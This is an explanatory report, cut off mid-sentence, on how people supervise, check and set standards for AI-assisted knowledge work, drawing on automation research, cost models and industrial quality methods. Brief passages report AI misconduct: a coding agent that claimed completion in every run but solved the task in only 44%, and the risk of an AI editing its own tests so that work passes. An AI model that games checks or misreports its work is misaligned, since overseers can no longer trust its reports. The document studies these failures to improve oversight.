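# Human oversight of AI-assisted knowledge work

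## From doing the work to supervising it

Human oversight of AI-assisted knowledge work means directing, checking and correcting work that an AI system drafts but that a person is still responsible for. Knowledge work produces information or judgement, such as a contract review, a diagnosis, a forecast or a piece of software. Lawyers, clinicians, analysts, engineers and researchers have begun to hand parts of it to AI. About half of American workers reported using AI in January 2026, according to *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

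Most of these systems run on a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. It builds its answers piece by piece through such predictions. Generative AI is the broader term for systems that produce text, images or code. A language model can give different answers to the same question, and an answer can be fluent but false. A hallucination is a statement a model produces that has no basis in fact or in the documents it was given. Armstrong and Shah mention the best-known kind of case, in which a lawyer's argument cited a court decision that did not exist.

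An AI agent takes a series of actions toward a goal, such as searching, editing files or sending messages, and it may take many of them before anyone looks at its work.

### Supervisory control

People were supervising automated systems before AI tools existed. When aircraft got autopilots and factories got computer-controlled machine tools, pilots and machinists stopped making every movement themselves and began to set up, watch and correct the machines that did. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call this supervisory control, in which a person plans, instructs, monitors and corrects an automated system that carries out the task. The standard account is Thomas Sheridan's. *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* (2019) quotes his definition, in which people are "intermittently programming and continually receiving information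 from a computer" while the computer itself runs the control loop, meaning it measures, decides and acts without waiting for anyone.

Sheridan divides the supervisor's job into five functions. Suppose a finance analyst has an agent prepare the monthly report on departmental spending.

- Plan: decide what the task is and how to do it. The analyst leaves the figures and the first draft of the commentary to the agent and keeps the forecast for herself.
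- Instruct (Sheridan's word is "teach"): turn the plan into directions the system can follow. She names the ledgers to use, defines an overspend as anything more than 5% above budget, and tells the agent to leave a gap where a figure is missing.
- Monitor: watch for signs that the work is going wrong. Halfway through, she looks at the list of files the agent has opened and finds last year's ledger among them.
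- Intervene: stop the system and redirect it, or take over. She halts the run and names the right ledger.
- Learn: use the experience next time. She adds the ledger's name to her standing instructions, and decides that the agent is not ready for the travel budget.

*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), which applies the scheme to programmers who supervise coding agents, describes two loops through these steps. The short loop runs from intervening back to instructing, as when the analyst names the right ledger and lets the agent carry on. The long loop goes through learning back to planning, so it changes what she delegates next month. Another version of the list, on the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) website, includes diagnosing the problem as a separate function between monitoring and intervening. Diagnosis may be the slowest part for office workers. The analyst can see at a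 glance that a total is wrong and still need an hour to find out why.

Monitoring is probably the least dependable of the five. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) gives two reasons. As a machine takes over more of a process, a supervisor can watch less of it without giving up the time that automation was supposed to save. People also watch badly over long periods, because their attention drifts and odd events start to look normal. The paper concludes that good supervision happens mostly before the run, in planning and instructing, and after it, in learning. This argument is philosophical and has no experiment behind it, but it starts from old observations.

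### What automation leaves to people

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the difficulty four decades earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The paper is about process plants, with some examples from flight decks.

Bainbridge describes a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The operator keeps the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. Bainbridge calls these tasks an arbitrary collection, since nobody chose them to suit people's strengths or to fit together into a job.

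The operator also has to monitor the machine. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Keeping a log doesn't ensure attention either, since operators can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The company also expects the operator to check that the machine is doing the job properly, even though it installed the machine because it does the job better than the operator. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". When a computer weighs more factors, faster, than a person can, the person cannot retrace its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company brought in the computer because human judgement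 was not good enough, it is unclear how far the person's judgement of the results can be trusted.

When something goes wrong, the operator has to take over, which requires practised skill and a picture of what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up that picture. The skill and the picture both come from doing the work, which the operator no longer does. Taking over also calls for more skill than usual, because the process is already going wrong. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would not have those skills. The most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may therefore need the most spending on training.

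Bainbridge's operators had minutes or seconds to act, and she says that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. A lawyer checking a draft summary of a contract has the contract to hand and an afternoon to read it. The points about vigilance and sudden takeover therefore apply best to someone watching an agent act live. The other two points, about checking work one did not do and losing the practice that checking depends on, apply even without time pressure.

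Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024), in *Ironies of Generative AI*, make the case that they do carry over. They reviewed studies of people using generative AI, many of them programmers with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, and set the results beside three decades of research on automation. They found four ways to lose time:

- Users move from producing work to evaluating it.
- They take on new chores, such as wording requests and adapting what comes back.
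- Suggestions interrupt them.
- Easy tasks get easier while hard ones get harder.

The move from producing work to evaluating it is closest to what Bainbridge described. Programmers come to understand code as they write it, so when they receive generated code, they have to build that understanding afterwards. One programmer said of a bug in generated code, "I don't understand it as well as I feel like I would've" after writing it by hand. The review describes an experiment by Vaithilingam and colleagues in which people using Copilot failed to finish their tasks more often than people using ordinary autocomplete, and were no faster when they did finish. It also cites a study of law exams in which AI-assisted answers were more likely to miss hidden issues.

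All this evidence comes from early 2024 or before, and models have improved so much since then that the failure rates are a poor guide to today's tools. The change of role remains, because someone still has to review a draft they did not write. The drafts are better now, but they are also longer, so if anything there is more to read.

### What companies and scientists report

Armstrong and Shah looked inside companies for the change from doing work to supervising it. Between 2023 and 2025, their group interviewed people at more than 20 firms in four sectors: healthcare and life sciences; retail; finance, insurance and real estate; and manufacturing. They also met representatives of more than 50 organisations. They found that the firms mostly used AI for three problems.

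In the bottleneck problem, near-routine tasks pile up and keep experts from harder work. Mass General Brigham, a hospital network, tried a tool that drafts replies to patients' messages for doctors and nurses to edit. In the cafeteria problem, a document needs input from many specialists, and someone has to track them down at lunch. The investment firm MFS explored having AI draft its answers to prospective clients from text the firm had already approved. The learning curve problem is the time a newcomer needs to learn a complicated field. One insurer planned to let its field staff ask questions of a system that summarises the relevant internal documents.

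Across these uses, Armstrong and Shah saw workers move from executing tasks toward supervising them. Lawyers who used to search piles of documents for similar clauses would now review the clauses that the software had found. The new role did not always demand less skill. With bottleneck and cafeteria tools, reviewers must already know what a good result looks like, and novices who can't tell gain little from the draft. Armstrong and Shah also point out that supervising automation can mean running a nuclear plant, which is interesting and well paid, or minding a factory machine, which is often neither.

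The study has clear limits. Most of the firms were large and long established, and the people interviewed were often managers, who may describe a job differently from the people doing it. A grant from Google paid for part of the work. Agents came up only near the end of the research, so most of the findings concern tools that write drafts and answer questions. Interviews can show that people now supervise AI's work, but they can't measure how many errors those people catch.

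Many scientists spend part of the time that AI saves them checking its output. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined a survey of 637 scientists with 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time back into research. In the survey, 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years toward later stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, quotes Codreanu as saying that, among scientists who save time, 89% spend more than a tenth of it checking AI outputs and 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours a week, a quarter is an hour and three quarters.

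The scientists made these estimates themselves. Hall notes that the respondents came from online panels, so frequent AI users may be over-represented, and several of the researchers work for Google. In *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed logs of actual use, covering more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. After about a third of requests, the scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output, and they did so more often when the request called for more expertise. What happened after the other two thirds is unknown, though scientists will have checked some of those answers elsewhere and used others without checking.

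### Control and oversight

People often describe all such arrangements as having a "human in the loop". *Humanwashing* (2026) objects that the phrase conveys almost nothing about what the person can do. Monitoring gives a person information about a process, while a control loop acts on it, and a person can have plenty of information without any means of acting.

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control from oversight. Control is what people or technical systems do before or during the work to prevent failures. Oversight is reviewing the work afterward or setting policy from above, to find and repair failures and give people reasons to avoid future ones. For example, requiring a manager to approve each email before an agent sends it is control, while auditing the sent emails every month is oversight. Manheim and Homewood add that oversight can't prevent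 anything without some form of control, because a person who spots a problem needs a way to stop it.

Whether a person oversees a system or acts as a control inside it can depend on where one draws the system's boundary. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. The inspector oversees finished products if the line and the inspector are treated as separate, but is a control if they are treated as one system, catching faults before anything ships. A lawyer who reads every AI draft before it goes to a client is in the same position. Anyone who counts the lawyer as a control should judge the whole arrangement by the errors that reach the client, however good the drafts are.

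*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight more broadly, as monitoring an AI system and intervening when necessary, which includes a radiologist correcting a report before it reaches the patient's doctor. This is the everyday meaning, and the one used in the phrase "human oversight of AI". The narrower pair of definitions is more useful for deciding whether a particular check can still stop an error or can only discover it.

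### Three practices from industry

Quality control is the methods a producer uses to keep output up to a standard. The producer writes the standard down, inspects some or all of the output against it, and traces faults to their causes. An inspector can check a bolt with a gauge, but deciding whether a summary has left out something important takes judgement, which makes a written standard for summaries harder to produce and probably more valuable.

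Maintenance keeps a system fit for use after installation, through routine tests, repairs and careful handling of changes. A system built on a language model needs maintenance even though the model does not wear out, because suppliers replace models, staff edit the instructions, and the incoming documents change. The people who check the output also need regular practice to keep their skills.

Consultation means seeking workers' views before management makes a decision about their work. It requires more than announcing the decision, but it doesn't give workers a veto. There are practical as well as moral reasons to consult workers. The most mature projects that Armstrong and Shah saw often needed support and feedback from experts close to the process. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process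 back to manual.

Suppose a company's legal team needs all three. An AI system drafts 400 contract summaries a month, and colleagues elsewhere in the company rely on them without opening the contracts. If carefully comparing a summary with its contract takes fifteen minutes, checking all of them takes 100 hours a month, well over half of one person's working time. The team also produces one long memo a week, which an agent researches and drafts, on questions such as whether the company can leave a contract early. Because the summaries are short and similar, the team can count the errors in them and see whether the rate is rising. The team can count hardly anything in a memo, and a wrong assumption early on can carry through to the final advice.

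## Deciding what to delegate and how closely to check

A legal team that needs a summary can write one by hand, check one the AI writes, or use the AI's summary unchecked. To choose, the team needs to estimate how often the AI gets this kind of task wrong, how much harm an error would do, whether anyone could undo it, and how much work checking takes compared with writing the summary by hand.

Suppose the AI makes a serious error in 4% of contract summaries. An error that passes every check and reaches the person who relies on the work is an escaped error, and here each one costs the company $1,000 on average. A lawyer's time costs $100 an hour, a check takes fifteen minutes, and writing a summary from scratch takes an hour. Lawyers make a serious error in 2% of the summaries they write themselves. The catch rate, meaning the share of real errors that a reviewer finds, is 70%. The expected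 cost of one summary is then:

- Unchecked: 4% of $1,000, or $40.
- Checked: $25 for the check, plus $12 for the errors that the reviewer misses, or $37.
- By hand: $100 for the work, plus $20 for the lawyer's own errors, or $120.

Delegating the summaries is clearly worthwhile, but checking them is only just worth the cost. A check is worth doing when the error rate, times the share of errors the check catches, times the cost of an uncaught error, exceeds the cost of the check. Here the benefit is $28 and the check costs $25. With a better tool that errs in 2% of summaries, the benefit falls to $14, and reading every summary against its contract is no longer worthwhile. But for contracts where an error would cost $10,000, checking is worthwhile even if the AI errs only once in 250 summaries. The team should therefore probably check all the summaries of its largest contracts and a sample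 of the rest.

These numbers are invented, and the catch rate is the one a real team is least likely to know. If the catch rate is 50% instead of 70%, the check is not worth doing.

Averages can also mislead when an error can't be undone. A team can correct a wrong renewal date in a summary if someone notices in time, but it can't recall an email that sent one supplier's prices to another. Checking the email is useful only before it goes out, and may be worthwhile even if it isn't justified on average, because a single loss could be more than the company can absorb.

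A lawyer might need two days to write the weekly memo and a day to check a draft properly, so delegating it saves a day. But if checking means rereading every source and redoing the reasoning, it can take as long as writing, and the lawyer might as well write the memo.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

A task can go wrong in several ways, and a single error rate doesn't distinguish between them. Engineers assess each one separately using a standard method called failure mode and effects analysis, which the US military set out in 1949 and car makers later adopted. A group of people who know the process list the ways each step could fail. They rate each failure from 1 to 10 on three scales: severity (how bad the effect is), occurrence (how often it happens) and detectability (how likely it is to go unnoticed, with 10 meaning almost certain). Then they multiply the three ratings and deal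 with the failures with the highest products first.

Suppose the legal team also has an agent that emails suppliers to ask for missing documents. Its analysis of three tasks might include these failures:

| Task | Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly memo | Assumes the wrong country's law applies | 8 | 5 | 7 | 280 |
| Contract summary | Leaves out an automatic renewal clause | 5 | 6 | 5 | 150 |
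| Supplier email | Attaches another supplier's contract | 9 | 2 | 8 | 144 |

The list of failures is useful even before anyone multiplies the ranks, because each failure calls for a different check. A lawyer can confirm which law applies before the agent starts the memo. A reviewer can search each contract for the word "renew". A person can approve every attachment before the agent sends the email, which might lower the email's detectability rank from 8 to 3 and the product of its ranks to 54.

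The multiplication is harder to defend. Ranks show order but not distance, so a severity of 9 is not 1.8 times as bad as a severity of 5. Suppose the summary failure happens once in 50 summaries and costs $1,000, while the email failure happens once in 5,000 emails and costs $200,000. The expected loss is $20 per summary and $40 per email, and the email error is also harder to catch, yet the summary has the higher product. Small disagreements about a rank can also reverse the order. Few people could tell a failure rate of one in 5,000 emails from one in 2,000, but moving the occurrence rank from 2 to 3 raises the email's product from 144 to 216, well above the summary's.

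In 2019 the American and German car industries replaced the product of the ranks in their joint handbook with a table that gives most weight to severity. An office team can similarly look first at everything with a severity of 8 or more, whatever its other ranks. Where the team can estimate real frequencies and costs, it should use those instead of ranks.

### When a rational worker doesn't check

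The discussion so far has treated the decision as the company's, but in practice the person reviewing a draft often decides how closely to check it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) works out mathematically what a perfectly rational worker would do.

The worker chooses d, the probability of handing a task to the AI, and s, the effort spent checking its output. Both range from 0 to 1. The detection function φ(s) is the probability that a check finds an error when there is one. It is zero without effort, and each extra bit of effort raises it by less than the one before. A worker who finds an error redoes the task by hand.

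A task can therefore succeed in three ways: the worker does it correctly, the AI does it correctly, or the AI gets it wrong and the worker notices and redoes it correctly. If the worker succeeds with probability p_w and the AI with probability p_a, the overall probability of success is

p(d, s) = (1 − d) p_w + d p_a + d (1 − p_a) φ(s) p_w

Doing the task by hand costs the worker C_w, running the AI costs C_a, and checking costs C_v(s). A delegated task therefore has an expected cost, including any redoing, of

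K(s) = C_a + C_v(s) + φ(s) (1 − p_a) C_w

Since the worker delegates with probability d, the average cost of a task is

cost(d, s) = d K(s) + (1 − d) C_w

With b for what the worker gains from success and ℓ for what the worker loses from failure, the worker's utility is

U(d, s) = b p(d, s) − ℓ (1 − p(d, s)) − cost(d, s)

The employer's utility has the same form, but it uses the employer's own gain and loss and includes only a fraction of the worker's cost.

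In the paper's example, the worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure. The employer gains 14 or loses 12, and bears 30% of the worker's cost. The worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand. The AI succeeds 65% of the time and costs nothing to use. Checking with effort s costs s, and the detection function is φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs), where α is the worker's checking ability, from 0 to 1. The cost of handwork, C_w, can range from 0 to 5, and this report uses the midpoint, 2.5.

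Doing the task by hand gives the worker a utility of 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 2.5 = 2.0. Delegating it without checking gives 8 × 0.65 − 6 × 0.35 = 3.1, so the worker delegates.

Whether the worker should also check the AI's output depends on the worker's ability, α. The AI errs 35% of the time. When the worker catches an error, redoing the task has a 75% chance of turning a failure into a success, which is a gain of 14, but redoing it uses up 2.5. Catching an error is thus worth 0.75 × 14 − 2.5 = 8. If φ(s) is the chance that checking with effort s catches an error, the net gain from checking is 0.35 × 8 × φ(s) − s, or 2.8φ(s) − s. The first bit of effort raises φ at a rate of 2α, so checking is worthwhile only if 5.6α > 1, or α is above about 0.18. Above that threshold, the best effort is s = (√(5.6α) − 1)/(2α).

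| What the worker does | Effort | Catch rate | Success | Worker's utility | Employer's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works by hand | – | – | 75% | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| Delegates, ability below 0.18 | 0 | 0 | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegates, ability 1 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |

The AI leaves the weak checker better off but the employer worse off. By delegating, the worker saves 2.5 in effort and loses only 1.4 from the ten-point drop in success. The employer saves 0.75 and loses 2.6. This can happen without automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without weighing contrary evidence. The worker knows exactly how often the AI fails and has decided that checking isn't worth the effort.

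Workers with ability slightly above 0.18 do check, but not well enough for the employer to benefit. With these numbers, the employer does better than with handwork only when ability exceeds about 0.37.

The change from handwork to delegation is abrupt because, for any given checking effort, the worker's utility is a straight line in d, the amount delegated. The best choice is to delegate everything if the line slopes up and nothing if it slopes down. For a worker too poor at checking for it to be worthwhile, the slope changes sign when the cost of handwork is 1.4. At 1.39, this worker does every task by hand and succeeds 75% of the time. At 1.41, the worker delegates everything unchecked and succeeds 65% of the time. A slightly heavier workload could be enough to cause this switch.

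Near such a boundary, getting better at checking can make a worker's results worse. When handwork costs 1.0, a worker with an ability just below 0.35 does everything by hand, while one just above it delegates everything and checks with an effort of 0.75. Success falls slightly, to 74%, and the employer's utility falls from 7.2 to 7.0. An employer who buys a better AI could see a larger drop in success among some of its staff. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, a weak checker whose handwork costs 1.0 stops working by hand and delegates without checking, so success falls from 75% to 70%.

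Among the remedies Huang and colleagues consider, training usually helps more when it improves checking than when it speeds up work done by hand. The employer can also pay for checking. In the worked example, a reward of 0.2 per unit of effort lowers the ability level at which checking starts from 0.18 to 0.14. But the employer has to be able to observe the effort, and time spent with a document open is a poor measure of it.

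The mathematical model covers one worker doing one task, with no colleagues and no later tasks, so it leaves out learning and loss of skill. It also assumes that a reviewer never mistakes a correct draft for a wrong one, and that redoing a task takes as long as starting afresh. Some of these simplifications matter less than others. For example, if delegating gets harder as the share delegated grows, the worker may delegate only part of the work, and the amount delegated changes gradually instead of jumping. Even then, workers who are weak at checking can still delegate more than the employer would like.

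The evidence from real work is thin. Huang and colleagues fit their equations to one clinician who read 38 cases both alone and with an AI's output. Alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 45% of cases. With the AI, the clinician did so in 39%, a drop of two cases, and took about a third less time. The AI by itself matched the experts in 37%. Huang and colleagues present this as an illustration of how to use the equations and don't claim that it validates them.

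The example also assumes that the worker knows how often the AI succeeds. A weak checker whose handwork costs 1.0 does everything by hand if they know the AI is right 65% of the time, but delegates everything if they believe it is right as often as they are.

### Error rates depend on the tool and the task

Published tests can give a team a rough idea of how reliable a tool is, provided the team reads the percentages correctly. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tests factual knowledge in fields that include law, health and software engineering. A model can answer a question or decline to. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The firm replaced some of the questions in October 2026, so older scores are not comparable with newer ones.

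Artificial Analysis reports a "hallucination rate", which measures guessing. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it got partly right or declined to answer. In October, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

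A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of the answers are wrong, because the questions that the model got right are not in the denominator. Claude Fable 5.2 shows how much difference this makes. At its highest setting it answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. It is therefore wrong on 12% of all questions, but that is 57% of the 21% it did not get right. The same arithmetic gives these results for every 100 questions:

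| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

The choice of model depends on whether someone will check the answers. Readers can see when a model has declined to answer, but they have to check an answer to find out that it is wrong. Carbon is therefore the safer choice if nobody will check, since it made 5 errors to Fable's 12. Fable is more useful if someone will check every answer anyway, because it leaves them much less to look up.

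The questions behind these figures test what a model recalls from its training, whereas a summarising tool is given the contract, so none of the figures is an error rate for contract summaries. A closer test is GDP.pdf, in which models answer questions about long professional documents and get credit for a task only if the response meets every criterion that experts wrote for it (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Neon passes 33.4% of the tasks, in line with the highest scores so far.

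That result looks poor partly because the scoring is strict. The test has 1,275 criteria for 100 documents, or about 13 each. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all 13 only about a third of the time. A legal team must likewise choose whether to count wrong items or summaries with any error. If each summary has 13 items, the share of wrong items will be far lower than the share of summaries with an error.

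Settings and versions also matter. Neon scored 33.4% at its "high" effort setting but 28.0% at the more expensive "extra-high" setting. Some of that gap may be chance, but a team shouldn't assume that paying for more effort will reduce errors on its own task. GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis' overall index but 14 points lower on a test of answering questions about software, because it was more likely to leave out key facts, which is also one of the worst errors in a contract summary.

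### The jagged frontier

People tend to judge how hard a task will be for an AI by how hard it is for them, which is unsafe. The best-known evidence is *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

About half of the consultants developed ideas for a new product through 18 tasks. Those with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced better work than those without it. The other half had to solve a business problem using figures and interviews, a task chosen because GPT-4 was bad at it. The right answer was reached by 84% of the consultants without AI, 71% of those with GPT-4, and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the introduction. The difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be partly chance, but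 both did much worse than the group without AI.

The wrong answers looked plausible. Graders also scored the responses for coherence, which rose from 5.9 without AI to 6.9 with AI and 7.3 with both AI and the introduction. The consultants with both also finished fastest, averaging about 26 minutes against 38 without AI. This group was right least often, but a manager who judged the work by its polish and speed would have preferred it.

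The experiment tested GPT-4, which is now several generations old, so a team can't use the boundary of what GPT-4 could do well in June 2023 to decide what to delegate now. The experiment also included only one task beyond that boundary, and that task was chosen deliberately, so the result can't show how common such tasks were.

The results for Neon and Sol suggest, though, that the unevenness has outlasted GPT-4. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. This is one commentator's judgement, and the benchmarks test models working alone, so neither shows whether today's professionals would spot the failures more often than the consultants did.

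For the legal team, a tool's success with a difficult memo is therefore weak evidence that its contract summaries are accurate, even if summarising seems easier. The team has to check a batch of summaries against the contracts, and keep separate error rates for different types of contract, such as leases and software licences, until it has reason to think the rates are the same.

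## Setting standards before the AI starts

Once the legal team has decided to delegate its contract summaries, it has to define a good summary. It can do this with acceptance criteria, which are written conditions, set before the work starts, that an output must meet. "Gives the last date on which the company can cancel" is a better criterion than "accurate and clear" because anyone with the contract can check it, whereas two reviewers can disagree about whether a summary is accurate and clear.

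The criteria should cover what the output is for, which sources the AI may use, what the output must contain, what the AI must not do, and when it must stop and ask. For a supplier contract, the team might write the following, with a last line for the reviewer:

- Purpose: a manager who has not read the contract will use the summary to decide whether to renew the contract, end it or approve a payment.
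- Permitted sources: the signed contract, its schedules and any signed amendments. Where an amendment changes a term, give the new term. Do not use emails, unsigned drafts or general knowledge about such contracts.
- Required contents: the parties, what the supplier provides, start date, end date, automatic renewal, last date for giving notice, price, price increases, payment deadline, rights to end the contract early, limits on liability, duties to protect data, and governing law. Beside each of these 13 items, give the clause number and the exact words that support it, or write "not found".
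- Forbidden moves: do not fill a gap with a guess or a typical term, turn "must" into "should", give legal advice, or edit or send any file.
- Stop and ask if a page is missing or unreadable, a signature is missing, two clauses conflict, or the contract refers to a document that is not in the folder. Name the page and the problem, and leave the summary unfinished.
- Verdict: reject the summary if a date, a price, the renewal term or a liability limit is wrong or missing. Correct anything else.

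If the AI leaves "automatic renewal" blank, the contract may have no such clause, or the AI may never have looked for one. A reviewer can test "not found" with a word search. A reviewer can also see in the documents whether the conditions for stopping were met. Telling the AI to "ask if you are unsure" would be weaker, since some leading models guess at more than half of the factual questions they fail to get right. If 5% of the 400 contracts have a missing page or a similar problem, someone will have to answer 20 questions a month.

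A capable model will meet some of these criteria without being told. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens, using 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, advising travellers and describing products) and instructions that left some of them out. In 41% of cases, the model still met the missing requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 71% for format requirements but only 23% for conditional ones, such as warning a traveller about the weather. Many of the traps in contracts are also conditional, such as the rule about amendments, which matters only when there is an amendment. When a supplier updated its model, large drops in performance were nearly twice as common on unstated requirements as on stated ones.

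Stating every requirement can also reduce the AI's accuracy. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy could drop by 19% as they added requirements, with the largest drops in smaller models. They tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones can probably handle longer lists. Reviewers need the full list of criteria, but the team can still focus the AI's instructions on the conditional items and on whatever the AI got wrong in trials.

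Criteria are less useful if someone can adjust them to fit the result. For *LoopTitan* (2026), a study of language-model design, AI agents ran experiments under specifications that researchers had written or approved. Each specification listed the models to compare, the settings that had to stay the same and why, and the settings that could vary and under what rules. The agents could repeat a run after an infrastructure failure, but never because a result looked wrong. The public record covers 482 runs, including 31 that failed or were stopped. An office team will sometimes have good reason to change its criteria after seeing a few drafts, but it should then apply the new criteria to the earlier drafts too.

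### First-article inspection

A factory about to make 10,000 brackets can fully measure the first one before making the rest. Engineers call this first-article inspection. *Subpart 9.3* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the US government's purchasing rules, lets an official require a supplier to pass such a test, after weighing the cost and delay against the risk of skipping it. *9.303 Use* lists when a test may be appropriate, including when the supplier is new, the process or specification has changed, production has stopped for a long time, or an earlier product developed a problem. An approved first article can also serve as the standard for the rest.

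The legal team can do the same by having the AI summarise one contract, then having a lawyer check all 13 items and read the whole contract for anything missing. The team should do this when it adopts a tool, and again when the model, the instructions or the type of contract changes. A difficult contract with an amendment, a renewal clause and a missing schedule is best, because it tests the conditional criteria. Two hours on this is worthwhile because the team might otherwise discover only at the end of the month that all 400 summaries ignored amendments.

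A language model can summarize one contract correctly and get the next one wrong, unlike a press, which will usually make more good brackets after the first. First-article inspection therefore finds faults that affect every summary, such as a missing instruction, but can easily miss occasional ones. If 20% of summaries contain a serious error, there is an 80% chance that the first has none and about a 33% chance that none of the first five do.

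Because no production run follows the weekly memo, a lawyer can instead approve the question, the governing law and the list of sources before the agent starts writing.

### Mistake-proofing

In 1961 the Japanese engineer Shigeo Shingo visited a factory where workers sometimes left a spring out of a switch that needed two. He had them put two springs in a dish before assembling each switch, so a spring left in the dish showed that the switch was incomplete. Shingo later called such methods *poka-yoke*, or mistake-proofing, which means designing work so that an error is impossible or obvious.

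If a summary has a separate space for each of its 13 items, an empty space shows that something is missing. A simple program can also reject a summary whose end date falls before its start date. Limiting what the AI can open prevents other errors. If the agent that emails suppliers can open only the folder of the supplier it is writing to, it can't attach another supplier's contract unless someone has misfiled it. This protection doesn't depend on the agent following instructions or on a reviewer staying alert.

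### Making output cheap to check

With the costs used earlier, a fifteen-minute check costs $25 and is worthwhile only if more than about 3.6% of the AI's summaries contain a serious error. If having the contract's words beside each item cut the check to five minutes, it would cost $8.33 and be worthwhile at any error rate above 1.2%. Checking all 400 summaries would then take 33 hours a month instead of 100.

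That calculation assumes that the reviewer still catches 70% of errors. Quotations make wrong statements easier to spot, but they can also distract the reviewer from clauses that the summary leaves out, so the reviewer still has to search the contract for those. A program can confirm that each quotation appears in the contract, but a person has to judge whether it supports the statement beside it.

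Citations also need a standard set in advance. Fahn and Li, in an essay on AI and the cost of checking, describe a 237-page Deloitte Australia report that contained apparent AI errors, including citations to papers that did not exist. Deloitte agreed in 2025 to refund part of its fee. Requiring a link and a copied passage with every citation would probably have exposed the nonexistent papers before delivery.

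In a spreadsheet, live formulas let a reviewer see how the AI calculated its figures. The reviewer can see which cells a formula adds and whether it misses the last row, but would have to add up the column to check a typed total of $1,240,000. Similarly, a cell that subtracts 90 days from a contract's end date shows how the AI calculated the notice deadline, and it updates if someone corrects the end date.

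A programmer can write the tests before the AI writes the code. A test for a program that calculates late fees might check that a $1,000 invoice, one month late at 1% a month, incurs a $10 fee. If the AI writes both the code and the tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into both. The AI must also not be able to edit the tests, and its report that it has finished is a poor substitute for passing them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes 1,750 runs. One model submitted work every time, but an external check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of its runs.

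Standard replies can take even less work to check, because a person can approve the wording once. Armstrong and Shah describe a technology company they call Zeta that used a language model to summarise customers' inquiries and sort them into categories. A scripted bot then sent the same reply to everyone in a category. Zeta did not want the language model to write the replies because it could not predict exactly what the model would say.

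If Zeta had 30 categories, its staff would have 30 replies to approve, however many customers wrote in. The language model could still put an inquiry in the wrong category, and the customer would then get a well-written answer to a different question. But a reviewer can check a category faster than a letter, and inquiries that fit no category can go to a person. The design is sensible, but Armstrong and Shah give no error rates to show how well it worked. Fahn and Li warn that firms can also standardise too much, favouring work that is easy to specify and check and leaving their staff little room for judgement.

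### An experiment with 280 research runs

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested several of these ideas together. They had AI agents carry out whole economic studies, including choosing a question, analysing a dataset and drafting a paper. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

In the baseline version, the AI wrote its own code for preparing and analysing the data, and each stage led automatically to the next. In the constrained version, fixed scripts handled the data and statistics, so the same inputs always gave the same results. A person also had to approve the research question, then the identification strategy (the argument for why a pattern in the data would show cause and effect), and finally publication. Because the person approved the strategy before seeing the final estimates, they could not favour whichever method gave the most exciting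 answer.

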